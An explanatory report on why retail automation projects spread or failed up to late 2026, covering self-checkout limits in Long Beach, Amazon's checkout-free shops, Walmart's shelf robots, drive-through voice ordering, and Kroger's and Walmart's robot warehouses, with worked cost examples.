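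Albertsons, which also owns Vons, immediately closed the self-checkout lanes at all four of its Vons supermarkets in the city and at one Albertsons store, a spokesperson confirmed in a report shared by UFCW Local 99. Signs in the Vons stores cited the ordinance by number as the reason, according to the Long Beach Post. The rival chain Ralphs kept its machines on at first.

By August 2026 the closures had spread. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, reported that city officials had surveyed 13 store managers and company representatives and concluded that 10 of the 13 affected stores had fully closed their self-checkout lanes, while the other three had restricted them. Retailers complained of longer lines and said they would take the rules into account before opening more stores. Union representatives said the law had lightened workloads, improved service and made stores safer.

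Staffing costs could explain many of the closures. Suppose the supermarket in the earlier example, with sales of $500,000 a week, has six machines and so needs a second attendant, at $1,764 a week. Even if the machines took 41% of sales, the $800 a week that the store gained with one attendant would become a loss of about $960. The store could run three machines with one attendant, but that person would supervise fewer sales for the same wage.

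Other parts of the ordinance may have been a bigger problem than the staffing ratio. The ordinance largely copied limits that Albertsons and other chains had already accepted in their 2025 union contracts. But it also banned sales of locked goods at self-checkout, which the contracts did not appear to do, and managers told the city that this ban kept drawing staff to the machines. Managers also struggled with the 15-item limit, because the machines may count each piece of fruit and each bottle deposit separately. The law also lets people sue over alleged violations. Albertsons may have closed its lanes partly in protest, but keeping them closed for almost a year is expensive.

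### A dislike of machines, or of bad service?

One view is that the backlash limits any automation that customers have to operate. Even after three decades of self-checkout, nearly half of Americans would still pick a cashier when the lines are equal, and using the machines for large purchases remains unpopular. CivicScience, an American polling company, recorded a two-year low in support for self-checkout even though slightly fewer users were reporting frequent errors.

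The opposing view is that customers dislike self-checkout because of thin staffing and bad design, and that the dislike will fade as both improve. CivicScience also found that people who often ran into errors were far more likely to prefer a cashier, although people who dislike the machines may remember more errors. In The Grocer's survey, 62% of users named technical problems as a disadvantage and 48% named slow help, while only 20% found the machines impersonal. Most (59%) said self-checkout had improved since they first used it.

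For small purchases, the evidence favours the view that service is the problem. Loyalty hardly differed between self-checkout and cashiers when customers bought six items, and most British users already choose a machine for a top-up shop. Customers have so far resisted self-checkout for large purchases, though the equipment may be the reason. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's have introduced self-checkouts with conveyor belts for full trolleys, and if customers take to them, the remaining resistance will look more like a result of poor design. The evidence is weakest on how many customers leave, because loyalty studies and polls record what people intend to do. To learn how many really go elsewhere, a chain would need to compare sales at similar stores with and without cashiers.

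Even if bad service is the cause, shops may not be able to afford enough staff to fix it. A busy supermarket might save money with one attendant for every five or six machines, but more than half of the supervisors in the ECR survey thought they could manage four machines at most.

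## What happened to checkout-free shops, shelf-scanning robots and voice ordering?

With self-checkout, customers scan their goods while an employee watches. Amazon built shops that were supposed to need neither the scanning nor the watching. Walmart sent robots down its aisles to check the shelves, and McDonald's tried software that took orders at drive-through speakers. Each company later gave up its project, but poor technology was the main cause only at McDonald's, which is now trying again.

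| | Checkout-free shops | Shelf-scanning robots | Voice ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known case | Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh | Walmart and Bossa Nova | McDonald's and IBM |
| What the system did | Charged customers for whatever they carried out | Checked which goods were on the shelves | Took orders at the drive-through |
| Live use | Open to the public from 2018 | Some time after 2015 | By 2022 |
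| Plan | Up to 3,000 Go shops by 2021 (reported) | 1,000 stores by the end of 2020 | A test |
| Peak | A few dozen Go shops and 47 Fresh stores | About 500 stores | Over 100 restaurants |
| Outcome | Withdrawal from most Fresh stores in 2024, closure of both chains in 2026 | Contract ended in 2020 | Test ended in 2024 |
| Company's explanation | No economic model that would allow large-scale expansion | "Trying other ideas" | Little detail |
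| What came next | Over 360 sites run by other firms | Staff and other machines | A new test with Google |

### How Just Walk Out works out a bill

With Amazon's Just Walk Out system, a customer scans a payment method at the entrance, takes goods from the shelves and leaves. Cameras track what people pick up, and sensors register the change in weight. If a shelf gets lighter by the weight of one can while one customer is reaching into it, the software can add a can to that customer's bill. It is harder to work out who took what when two people reach for the same shelf, or when somebody puts a yoghurt back among the cereals.

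More than 1,000 remote employees reviewed cases where the software failed and labelled video to train the system, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarises reporting by The Information. In mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, far above Amazon's target of 20 to 50. The company said the share of sales needing review had fallen since then.

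Some of these reviews probably confirmed a correct guess, and a single sale may have needed several, so the software didn't necessarily get 70% of purchases wrong. But the reviews affect whether the system saved any labour. If a review takes one minute, and a cashier takes one minute to serve somebody with a sandwich and a drink, then 1,000 sales would take a cashier nearly 17 hours, and the 700 reviews would take about 12. At 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, the reviewers would need only 50 minutes. Remote staff can work where wages are lower, so Amazon may have saved money even in 2022, but it also had to pay for cameras, sensors and computing.

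Just Walk Out took 2,000 technologists and hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud computing to train and run. If Amazon had spent $300 million on development, the cost would have been $100,000 a shop across 3,000 shops, but almost $4 million a shop across 80. Amazon therefore needed either a very large chain or other firms that would pay to use the system.

### From 3,000 planned shops to none

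Amazon began testing its first Go shop, in Seattle, with employees in 2016 and opened it to the public in January 2018. That September, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering a plan to open up to 3,000 Go shops by 2021, but it never had more than a few dozen.

In 2020 Amazon extended the system to Amazon Fresh, its new chain of larger grocery stores. It opened 63 in the United States and Britain in two years, most with Just Walk Out. The pandemic hurt Amazon's physical shops, and in September 2022 the company stopped opening new grocery stores until mid-2024. In 2023 it closed eight Go shops in Seattle, New York and San Francisco.

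In 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most of the 47 Fresh stores that had it and replaced it with the Dash Cart, a trolley that lets customers scan goods as they shop and shows a running total. Tony Hoggett, an Amazon executive, said that people buying a lot of groceries wanted to know what they were spending, whereas Just Walk Out emailed them a receipt after they had left. Amazon kept Just Walk Out in its Go shops and some small British Fresh stores.

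On January 27, 2026, Amazon announced that it would close both its Go and Fresh chains. *Amazon tears down Go in brick-and-mortar reset* (Oreskovic, 2026) lists 15 Go and 57 Fresh stores remaining, citing the news site GeekWire, while *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores* (Wahba, 2026) lists 14 and 58, the same total of 72. Amazon said that it had not yet found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". It would convert some sites into branches of Whole Foods Market, the grocery chain it has owned since 2017, and open more than 100 new Whole Foods stores over the next few years.

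### Why a stadium and not a supermarket?

Just Walk Out itself survived. Amazon says the system runs at more than 360 sites belonging to other firms, in five countries, and in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. At a hospital run by the American health group BayCare, it cut the cafeteria wait from 25 minutes to three. Fans at Toronto's Scotiabank Arena can buy snacks in 30 seconds. Amazon sells the system and presumably chose flattering examples, but they show where it is most useful.

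A stadium makes many of its sales in a few short breaks. If four cashiers each serve one customer a minute, they can serve 60 people in a 15-minute break. Those still in line may give up and go back to their seats, so a faster checkout brings in sales that the stadium would have lost. Stadiums also charge high prices relative to what they pay for the food, which leaves more money for cameras. A supermarket has quieter periods and thinner margins, and its customers will usually wait in a long line because they have already filled a trolley.

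Large baskets also give the software more chances to make a mistake. If it identifies 99% of items correctly, it will get 98% of two-item purchases completely right, but only 67% of 40-item ones. Every mistake costs the shop money, annoys a customer or takes up a reviewer's time. The system can also be hard to install in existing supermarkets, because it needs high ceilings and sometimes requires extensive remodelling.

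Two rival firms did no better with ordinary shops. Grabango, which produced the 3.5% estimate of losses at self-checkout, wanted to equip existing supermarkets but closed in October 2024 when it could not raise enough money. Standard AI switched from checkout-free shopping to software that analyses shoppers' behaviour.

Even with the stadiums, checkout-free shopping has spread slowly. Eight years after a barcode scanner was first used in a working shop, about a fifth of American supermarkets had one, whereas Just Walk Out was at a few hundred sites eight years after Amazon Go opened to the public. The comparison is a little unfair, because a scanner suits almost any supermarket and Just Walk Out may suit only places where people are in a hurry and buy little. If so, it may be closer to saturation than it appears from the small number of sites.

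### The robots in Walmart's aisles

Bossa Nova Robotics made a wheeled robot that photographed shop shelves so that staff would know what had run out. Walmart worked with the company for about five years before ending the contract. In January 2020 the two firms announced that they would expand the robots from 350 stores to 1,000 by the end of the year. Retail Dive put the planned total at almost a quarter of Walmart's roughly 4,500 stores.

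Walmart had robots in 500 stores, half the number planned, when it ended the contract later that year. Bossa Nova laid off half of its staff and began looking for other customers.

Retail Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Walmart had found other ways to track its stock. Some used different machines, and another relied on employees, who were walking the aisles more often to collect goods for online orders. While collecting those goods, they could also spot empty shelves, which was part of the robots' job.

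The robot could therefore become a worse investment even if it worked as well as before. Suppose it finds 100 empty spaces a day in a shop, all of which staff used to miss. If order pickers start to notice 70 of these, the robot adds only 30 but costs the same. A more accurate robot might find 110 spaces, which would make up little of the difference. Online grocery orders surged in the pandemic, so Walmart's need for robots probably shrank while it was buying more of them.

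Walmart was still interested in robots. It kept the floor-cleaning machines it had introduced in 2018 and went ahead with expanding a pilot of automated order picking. The growth in online orders didn't make the cleaning machines redundant, because the workers who pick orders don't clean the floor.

Shelf scanning later made some progress at other chains. Schnucks, a grocer in the American Midwest, announced in 2021 that it would put a rival robot, Simbe Robotics' Tally, in all of its stores, and BJ's Wholesale Club did the same in 2023. In 2022 Walmart's own warehouse chain, Sam's Club, added scanners to the robot floor scrubbers in nearly 600 clubs. The scrubbers were already travelling up and down the aisles, so the savings from scanning had to cover only the cost of the scanners, not of whole robots.

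Some retailers have tried fixed cameras pointed at the shelves. These can detect a gap at any time of day, whereas a robot detects it only when passing, but a large shop needs a great many cameras. Announcements by chains and manufacturers show that both methods found buyers after 2020, but not how common either was by 2026.

### McDonald's gives up and Taco Bell hesitates

Voice ordering replaces the employee who talks to drivers over a headset. The software turns speech into text, matches it to the menu, asks the driver for any missing details and sends the order to the kitchen. If it can't complete the order, an employee takes over.

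McDonald's tested automated voice ordering with IBM at over 100 American restaurants. It ended the partnership in June 2024 and said it would remove the equipment by the end of July, after several videos of botched orders had spread on TikTok, Fortune (2024) reported. A spokesperson said the work had given McDonald's "the confidence that a voice ordering solution for drive-thru" would have a place in its restaurants. This was true, though companies often make similar claims when they end a pilot.

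Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, reported in 2024 that large chains were adopting voice ordering more slowly than small ones because a chain operating across the United States has to handle many dialects and ways of ordering. Smaller chains such as Krystal and Checkers & Rally's had already adopted it in some form.

Taco Bell was the first of the ten largest American chains to take voice ordering much further. It had voice AI at more than 100 restaurants in mid-2024 and planned to add hundreds. But in August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was rethinking the technology's future. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), a summary for business students, concluded that for now drive-through ordering looked like "a task only people can handle".

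Ten months later, despite the rethink, Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states and had signed a new deal to add more, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus* (2026). Growth may have slowed since. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) still gave the number as more than 890, a little over a tenth of the chain's American restaurants.

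### What mystery shoppers found

The best independent evidence comes from Intouch Insight, a company that sends people to pose as restaurant customers. Its shoppers made 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI in the summer of 2025 and another 120 a year later. The figures below are from its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), and the last row is calculated from their results.

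| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct orders at restaurants with voice AI | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Correct orders at all 13 chains in the main study | 87% | 89.3% |
| Customers at voice AI restaurants who had to repeat something | 34% | nearly 30% |
| Orders that the AI finished, out of those it started | 77% | 84% |

In 2025, restaurants with voice AI made more mistakes than average, and 62% of the wrong orders involved a special request, such as leaving out an ingredient. Orders were correct 81% of the time when the AI handled the whole order and 95% of the time when an employee took over. By 2026, restaurants with voice AI were slightly more accurate than the average for all chains.

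The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% may overstate the improvement, since it amounts to ten more correct orders out of 120, and some of those could be luck. The 2026 figure also seems to cover all 120 visits, including 28 in which the AI took none of the order, although the restaurant reportedly used it. If staff switch the system off or talk to drivers themselves on almost a quarter of visits, counting a chain's 890 equipped restaurants overstates how much it uses voice AI.

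The apparent gain in speed has disappeared. In 2025, restaurants using AI served customers about 20 seconds faster than the average for all 13 chains, which included some very slow ones. In 2026, Intouch Insight compared restaurants using AI with others in the same three chains (Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's). The average visit took 5 minutes 14 seconds with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds without. But customers at the AI restaurants heard a suggestion to buy something extra on 79% of visits, 20 percentage points more than at the chains' other restaurants.

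QSR Magazine's 2026 report, which also used mystery shoppers at these three chains, found that the AI completed 40% of orders without an employee's help, twice the share of the year before, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Intouch's figure is much higher, at 64% even when all 120 of its visits are counted, including those where the AI never spoke. QSR Magazine may have used a stricter definition of help. According to both sources, the software is improving but still needs a person nearby.

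Results also vary widely between chains. In a separate 2025 Intouch Insight study, employees had to step in on 22% of AI orders. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* breaks this down into 33% at Wendy's, 30% at Taco Bell and 3% at Bojangles, a chicken chain. The article credits Bojangles' supplier, Hi Auto, and reads rather like an advertisement for it. If the 120 visits were split evenly between the three chains, employees stepped in on one order at Bojangles and 12 or 13 at each of the others, a gap too large to be chance. Hi Auto's software may be better, or people may order fried chicken in simpler ways than tacos.

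### Where the chains stand in late 2026

| Chain | Voice ordering |
|---|---|
| Taco Bell | More than 890 restaurants |
| Bojangles | More than 400 restaurants in 2025 |
| Checkers & Rally's | 1.1 million AI orders a month; more than 360 drive-throughs planned by the end of March 2027 |
| Wendy's | In use at some restaurants, with a system powered by Google |
| Burger King | In use at some restaurants |
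| McDonald's | Testing a new system, also powered by Google |
| Chick-fil-A | Has decided against it |

PYMNTS reports that since January 2026 Checkers & Rally's has halved the share of orders that need an employee, and that its voice-ordering system can follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish mid-order.

McDonald's announced its second attempt at voice ordering in June 2026, two years after ending the first. The voice assistant, Archy, began at five restaurants and is part of a larger system, ArchIQ, that also monitors stock and kitchen equipment. A franchise owner wrote on X that Archy completed 90% of orders without human help, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that an X account called McFranchisee also claimed that Archy had handled more than a million transactions, and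 said that every American McDonald's was receiving Google hardware ahead of a wider rollout. A million transactions would be 200,000 per restaurant, so the total probably includes other sites or a long period of earlier testing.

In October the company was still testing Archy and put its accuracy at more than 90%, according to *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026). *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch* (Gritton, 2026) reported that by November the company was describing the wider programme as moving into action and planned to deploy ArchIQ. This plan does not yet prove that the voice assistant is being rolled out, because a chain can deploy the stock and kitchen tools without it.

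Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says the chain will use AI behind the scenes but keep people taking orders, because customers value the hospitality. The chain's results make this a reasonable choice. In Intouch's 2026 study of 13 chains, Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-through, at just over seven minutes, yet 98% of its customers were satisfied, second only to Starbucks. A chain whose customers like its staff this much has more to lose from automation than one whose customers mainly want speed.

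The savings in wages are also modest. Hi Auto says its system takes more than 100 million orders a year at roughly 1,000 restaurants, or about 270 a day at each. If each order takes 45 seconds, an employee would spend about three and a half hours a day listening to them. Software that completed 84% of the orders would save just under three of those hours. At $15 an hour, that is $43 a day, or about $16,000 a year, before the cost of the system. The restaurant would also find it hard to shorten a shift, because the time is saved less than a minute at a time, often while the same employee is taking payments or pouring drinks.

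That may be why chains talk more about easier work than about smaller crews. Taco Bell says staff at restaurants with voice AI quit less often. Lower turnover could be worth more than the saved minutes, since hiring and training are expensive. But the restaurants that got the system early may have been better run to begin with. Many chains have trouble turning technology into profit. Gritton cites a survey of 147 executives at large American fast-food companies, in which only about half reported meaningful benefits from even the most common digital tools. Two equipment makers helped produce the survey, and they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

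### Bad technology, bad shops and cheaper alternatives

McDonald's trial with IBM is the clearest example of a pilot that failed because of its technology. The restaurants, menu and customers were much the same in 2026 as in 2024. The software was the main change, and it was enough to bring McDonald's back to voice ordering. Labor costs and weak business explain the failure less well, because a human order-taker was no cheaper in 2024 than in 2026 and the restaurants were doing fine.

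Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most Amazon Fresh stores in 2024 and still closed them in 2026, so the system's cameras were not the reason those stores failed. Wahba blames weak merchandise in both chains and notes that Amazon also closed its bookstores, "4-star" shops and clothing stores, none of which depended on checkout-free shopping.

The Go shops are harder to judge, since they kept the system to the end. Better sandwiches might have saved them, but a system that greatly reduced costs would have let Amazon charge less for the same sandwiches. The need for so many reviews suggests that the system did not greatly reduce costs, at least in 2022. Oreskovic thinks the idea never caught on with consumers and the shops remained a curiosity. The shops probably failed both because they gave people little reason to visit except the technology and because the technology cost too much for a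 few dozen shops to support.

Walmart dropped its shelf-scanning robots for a cheaper alternative, and in 2024 Amazon did the same in its Fresh stores, replacing Just Walk Out with the Dash Cart, which makes customers do some scanning but needs no ceiling cameras. When a cheaper alternative exists, improving the original machine doesn't necessarily help. A robot that misses half as many empty shelves is worth little more to a shop whose staff walk past those shelves all day, although halving the mistakes made by voice software would make it much more valuable to a restaurant. Shelf scanning became attractive to Sam's Club once it could be done without a dedicated robot.

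## Why did some robot warehouses spread and others close?

Warehouse robots don't have to deal with shoplifters or impatient customers, and a firm can rearrange a warehouse around them far more freely than a shop. Some have spread widely. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, and Walmart has ordered automation for all 42 of its regional distribution centres. Yet Kroger opened only eight of the 20 robot warehouses it had planned, then closed three of them. The robots made picking groceries cheaper, but the warehouses had too few orders.

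### What the robots do

| Design | How it works | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves to workers | Flat robots slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who takes out the item | Amazon |
| Grid | Robots run along the top of a block of stacked crates, lift out the right one and bring it to a worker or a robotic arm | Ocado and its partners, including Kroger |
| Store deliveries | Machines unpack incoming pallets, store the boxes and stack a new mix of boxes for each shop | Walmart, with equipment from Symbotic |
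| Small units | A compact system inside or beside a shop assembles online orders | Walmart and others, mostly in pilots |

The designs depend on different kinds of demand. Symbotic's machines supply shops, and Walmart has to fill its shelves whether or not anyone orders groceries online. The other designs mostly handle online orders, so they are busy only if enough people order online.

Some designs also make it easier to start small. A firm can start using shelf-carrying robots in one part of a warehouse and buy more later. A firm can add robots to a grid too, but first it has to pay for the grid and the building around it.

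### Amazon buys its supplier

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made shelf-carrying robots, for $775 million. The robots brought shelves to workers, who would otherwise have spent much of their shift walking between them. Kiva had been selling the robots to other retailers, but Amazon soon ended those sales and kept the robots for its own use. The counts below are rounded and come from Amazon's public statements.

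| Year | Amazon's robots |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 15,000 |
| 2015 | 30,000 |
| 2016 | 45,000 |
| 2017 | 100,000 |
| 2019 | 200,000 |
| 2021 | 350,000 |
| 2022 | 520,000 |
| 2023 | 750,000 |
| 2025 | 1 million |

Amazon's robot count grew by a little over 40% a year between 2015 and 2025, but by only about 15% a year in the last two years. Amazon added 230,000 robots between its 2022 and 2023 counts and 250,000 in the two years after that, so it may have passed the steepest part of its S-curve. The total mixes several kinds of robot. Amazon describes its millionth robot as "deployed", so the total may also include robots it has since scrapped.

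The Kiva design has lasted. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes its descendants, the Hercules robots, at work in Kent, near Seattle. By contrast, Amazon ended tests of Scout, a robot that delivered parcels along pavements, in 2022. In early 2026 it halted Blue Jay, a warehouse robot with several arms, only months after unveiling it. Amazon could drop both without closing a warehouse because neither was essential to running one.

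Amazon is far from typical. In 2016 the logistics company DHL estimated that 80% of warehouses were entirely manual and only 5% were automated, with the rest using simpler machinery such as conveyor belts. The automated share has probably risen since then, but the number of robots at Amazon is weak evidence of how much.

### Walmart takes four years over one warehouse

Walmart's system began with a single trial. Symbotic and Walmart's *Walmart Teams Up with Symbotic to Implement Industry-Leading Supply Chain Automation System* dates the first installation to 2017, in Brooksville, Florida. The two firms spent four years improving the system before they announced in July 2021 that it would go into 25 more regional centres. In 2022 they extended the plan to all 42.

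Grocery Dive reported that Walmart expected 65% of its stores to receive goods from automated distribution centres by the end of 2025. Late that year, Walmart put the share at about 60%. If at least half of the stores were receiving goods from these centres by then, the deployment lag from the Brooksville trial was at most eight years, compared with 11 to 15 years for the barcode scanner in American supermarkets.

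This measure is generous, though, because a store counts even if only some of its goods come from an automated centre. A few decisions can also move the figure a lot, since 42 centres supply roughly 4,500 stores and automating one centre can change the count by about a hundred. Scanners, by contrast, had to spread through thousands of separate shops.

The figures understate how hard the work has been. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes Walmart's trouble with "breakpack", the job of taking items out of cardboard boxes to send them out individually. The company and its suppliers tried robots that didn't work or cost too much, then designed small wheeled ones that are now going into more than a dozen warehouses. Walmart's usual shipping boxes are too big for the automated systems, the small robots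 break down too often, and some goods, such as big bags of dog food, don't fit. Walmart also has to refit warehouses without interrupting their daily work, according to ynet's *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026), an Israeli summary of the same report.

Tangermann (2026), in *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities*, highlights another of the Journal's findings, that engineers at the automated warehouses now cost Walmart more than unskilled workers do. Total pay may still have fallen, because the unskilled payroll shrinks as robots take over. If a warehouse cut that payroll from $20 million to $6 million and spent $7 million on engineers, the engineers would cost more than the remaining workers, but total pay would fall by $7 million. Whether the warehouse saved money overall would depend on the price of the equipment.

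Walmart evidently thinks the problems are worth solving. On October 29, 2026, three weeks after the Journal's report, it committed about $6 billion more to Symbotic. The money will add to the automation at 25 of the regional centres, and $125 million of it will pay for research into better racking, picking and related work, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*. Walmart had already ordered systems for every regional centre and could have stopped there, though its stake in Symbotic and its earlier commitments may also have influenced the decision.

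Symbotic took much longer to become profitable than to win customers. It made its first full-year profit, $133 million, in the financial year ending in 2026, nine years after the Brooksville installation. Only $28 million of that belonged to its ordinary shareholders (Ehsan, 2026, *Walmart's Robot Warehouse Partner Symbotic Just Had Its First Profitable Year*). So for most of the rollout, Symbotic's investors bore some of the cost of automating Walmart's warehouses.

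### Kroger's twenty warehouses

Kroger signed its deal with Ocado in May 2018, when online groceries looked like the next market where it would compete with Amazon. Ocado had shown in Britain that a grocer could deliver from large robot warehouses without any shops. Kroger planned 20 of them across the United States. Each would send orders by truck to smaller depots, called spokes, and vans would take them from there to customers' homes.

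The first warehouse opened in Monroe, Ohio, in April 2021, almost three years after the deal. Kroger then opened seven more before it paused construction in September 2023.

| Site | Opened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe, Ohio | April 2021 | Still open |
| Groveland, Florida | June 2021 | Closed in 2026 |
| Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin | June 2022 | Closed in 2026 |
| Frederick, Maryland | June 2023 | Closed in 2026 |
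| Atlanta, Denver, Detroit and one in Texas | By late 2023 | Still open, with extra capacity ordered for Detroit |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | Planned for 2026 | Cancelled |
| Phoenix, Arizona | Planned for 2026 | Delayed by two years |

The opening dates for the closed sites come from WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers?*. The article says that some of the sites ran for barely 18 months, but by its own dates even Frederick ran for about two and a half years, which is still very short for a purpose-built warehouse.

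Closing warehouses was expensive for Kroger, which took a $2.6 billion charge and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million. Chain Store Age's *Kroger to pay $350 million to automation partner* notes that the charge may or may not include the payment. Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites* explains the payment as compensation for fees that Ocado would have earned at the three sites. Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in fees in 2026, so the payment equals about seven years of fees at that rate. Some of it may be for Charlotte, since Ocado had at first expected just over $250 million for the closures, according to Mistry in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*.

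Kroger expected the closures and other changes to its online business to improve annual profit by about $400 million. If that figure is right, the changes would recover the $350 million in less than a year. Most of the $2.6 billion was probably money Kroger had already spent and could not get back by keeping the warehouses open.

### Why the orders didn't come

Kroger said the network had not met its financial expectations. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports a more specific explanation from Rodney McMullen, the chief executive who had made the deal. He said the robots had cut the cost of picking and packing, but Kroger did not deliver enough groceries to make up for the extra cost of driving them further. His successor, Ron Sargent, thought Kroger had put too much money into projects like the warehouses and too little into new shops.

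Ocado gave less weight to the model's faults. Its chief executive, Tim Steiner, said the technology had "evolved significantly" and now suited more uses. But earlier in 2025, Ocado's chairman had admitted that growth at its partners' warehouses was slower than either side had expected, according to Supply Chain Dive.

Outside observers gave three main reasons. Ken Fenyo, the former Kroger executive, blamed the warehouses' locations outside cities, where few people ordered and vans had to drive far. Suzy Davidkhanian, an analyst at eMarketer, said shoppers had returned to stores after the pandemic. Grocery Dive pointed to competition from Instacart and DoorDash, which send people to collect groceries from ordinary stores and can deliver in as little as 30 minutes. Kroger had bet that customers would accept slower delivery in exchange for reasonable prices.

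The return to stores is the weakest of these explanations. Kroger's online sales grew by 17% in the quarter that ended shortly before it announced the closures, their sixth quarter of double-digit growth. But too few of the online orders suited three distant warehouses. Florida was especially hard because Kroger had almost no supermarkets there and had to build its customer base from scratch.

The Detroit warehouse shows that the same equipment could do well elsewhere. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025) said that the site should exceed its original design capacity by 50%. Detroit and the closed sites shared an owner, a supplier and a basic design, so local demand is a much better explanation for the closures than poor robots.

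### What a half-empty warehouse costs

Ocado's lost fees of $50 million a year for three sites come to about $17 million per site, which gives a rough idea of the fixed cost. Suppose a warehouse costs this much each year whether or not it is busy, can handle 3 million orders a year, and needs $4.50 of labour per order. Suppose also that a shop employee takes 40 minutes to collect the same order, which costs $12 at $18 an hour. The fee is based on real figures, but the other numbers are illustrative.

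| Share of capacity in use | Orders a year | Fixed cost per order | Labour per order | Total per order | Picking in a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million | $5.67 | $4.50 | $10.17 | $12 |
| 76% | 2.27 million | $7.50 | $4.50 | $12.00 | $12 |
| 50% | 1.5 million | $11.33 | $4.50 | $15.83 | $12 |
| 25% | 750,000 | $22.67 | $4.50 | $27.17 | $12 |

A full warehouse saves $5.5 million a year compared with picking in shops, but a half-full one loses $5.75 million. The robots work equally well in both cases. The warehouse needs to be about three-quarters full to break even, not counting the cost of the building.

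Distance makes this much worse. If the longer drive adds $2 to each order, even a full warehouse costs $12.17 per order, more than the shop. This fits McMullen's account of cheaper picking and more expensive delivery. A site like Detroit could still cost less than the shop. If it handled 4.5 million orders for the same fixed cost, each would cost $10.28, including the extra $2 for delivery. Kroger presumably pays something for the extra capacity, so the real gain would be smaller.

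Faster robots would help less than extra orders. If better machines halved labour costs to $2.25 an order, the half-full warehouse would still cost $13.58 an order, not counting the longer drive. Filling the warehouse would save more than twice as much as halving labour costs.

A robot warehouse is less risky for a grocer that already has online orders to move into it. In July 2026, Ocado Group (2026) announced a warehouse for a European retailer, due to open in the 2028 financial year. The retailer's existing online orders will fill just over half of its capacity at opening. On the figures above, the warehouse would lose money at first and would need about 45% more orders to break even. If orders grew by 13% a year, as they recently did at Ocado's own British grocery business, that would take about three years. Kroger had to find many of its customers first and then wait for their orders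 to grow.

### The other warehouses in 2026

Ocado's British grocer, which it owns jointly with Marks & Spencer, shows how well the model can perform with enough customers. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports that the grocer's warehouse costs, including labour, were 5.7% of sales. The grocer made a small profit before tax on the company's preferred measure, after a loss a year earlier.

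Ocado's wider business is less secure. Its revenue rose by 54% in the first half of 2026, but nearly all the increase was one-off income after Kroger and the Canadian grocer Sobeys closed warehouses. Excluding that income, revenue grew by 1%. Partners' warehouses outside Britain handled 27% more goods, so the sites that stayed open were getting busier. Ocado had 23 warehouses worldwide and had won a new British partner, the supermarket chain Asda. In August, Ocado and the retailer Lotte opened their first warehouse in South Korea (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*).

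Openings keep being delayed, however. Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) reports that Kroger's Phoenix warehouse is now two years behind schedule. The opening of Lotte's second warehouse, in Seoul, has been pushed back to 2029. Kroger still runs its five surviving sites but said in late 2025 that it would keep monitoring them, so their future is also uncertain.

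Other grocers have also given up grids. GIANT, an American supermarket chain, is closing a Philadelphia hub that uses a system from the Norwegian company AutoStore. WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Why GIANT Is Shutting Down Its AutoStore E-Commerce Hub* argues that such systems do what their designers intended but can't adapt quickly if customers start to want smaller or faster orders. The retailer then bears the loss.

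### Robots at the back of the shop

Small units seem to solve the problem of distance, because the goods are already close to customers, who can collect their own orders. A firm can also try one shop at a time. But a single shop has far fewer orders to spread the cost of the machine over.

Walmart put automated towers in more than 1,500 stores for customers to collect online orders, but had unplugged them by April 2021, according to Retail Brew (2021). This was partly because customers had come to prefer kerbside collection and home delivery. In 2020 Walmart also tested Alphabot, a system of automated carts in an extension behind a New Hampshire store. The carts fetched packaged, chilled and frozen goods, but employees still picked the fresh food and checked and bagged each order, according to RetailWire's *Will Walmart’s decision to scrap robots have far-ranging effects?*

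In early 2025 Walmart sold its robotics business to Symbotic and agreed to pay the company $520 million to develop a new small system. If the system meets performance targets, Walmart will buy it for 400 stores. RTTNews reported that this order would add more than $5 billion to Symbotic's future work. In August 2026, *Walmart equipping a store with Symbotic fulfillment system* (Garland, 2026) reported that the system in one store should start working in about six months. By November Symbotic was installing it in two stores, and Walmart had not yet placed the order for 400.

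At $5 billion for 400 stores, that order works out to $12.5 million per system, or $1.25 million a year over ten years. If each system saved $7.50 per online order, as in the warehouse example, a store would need about 167,000 online orders a year, or roughly 460 a day, to break even. The saving is a guess, and the price probably covers years of software and maintenance as well as the equipment, but a store with 100 online orders a day would fall far short of breaking even.

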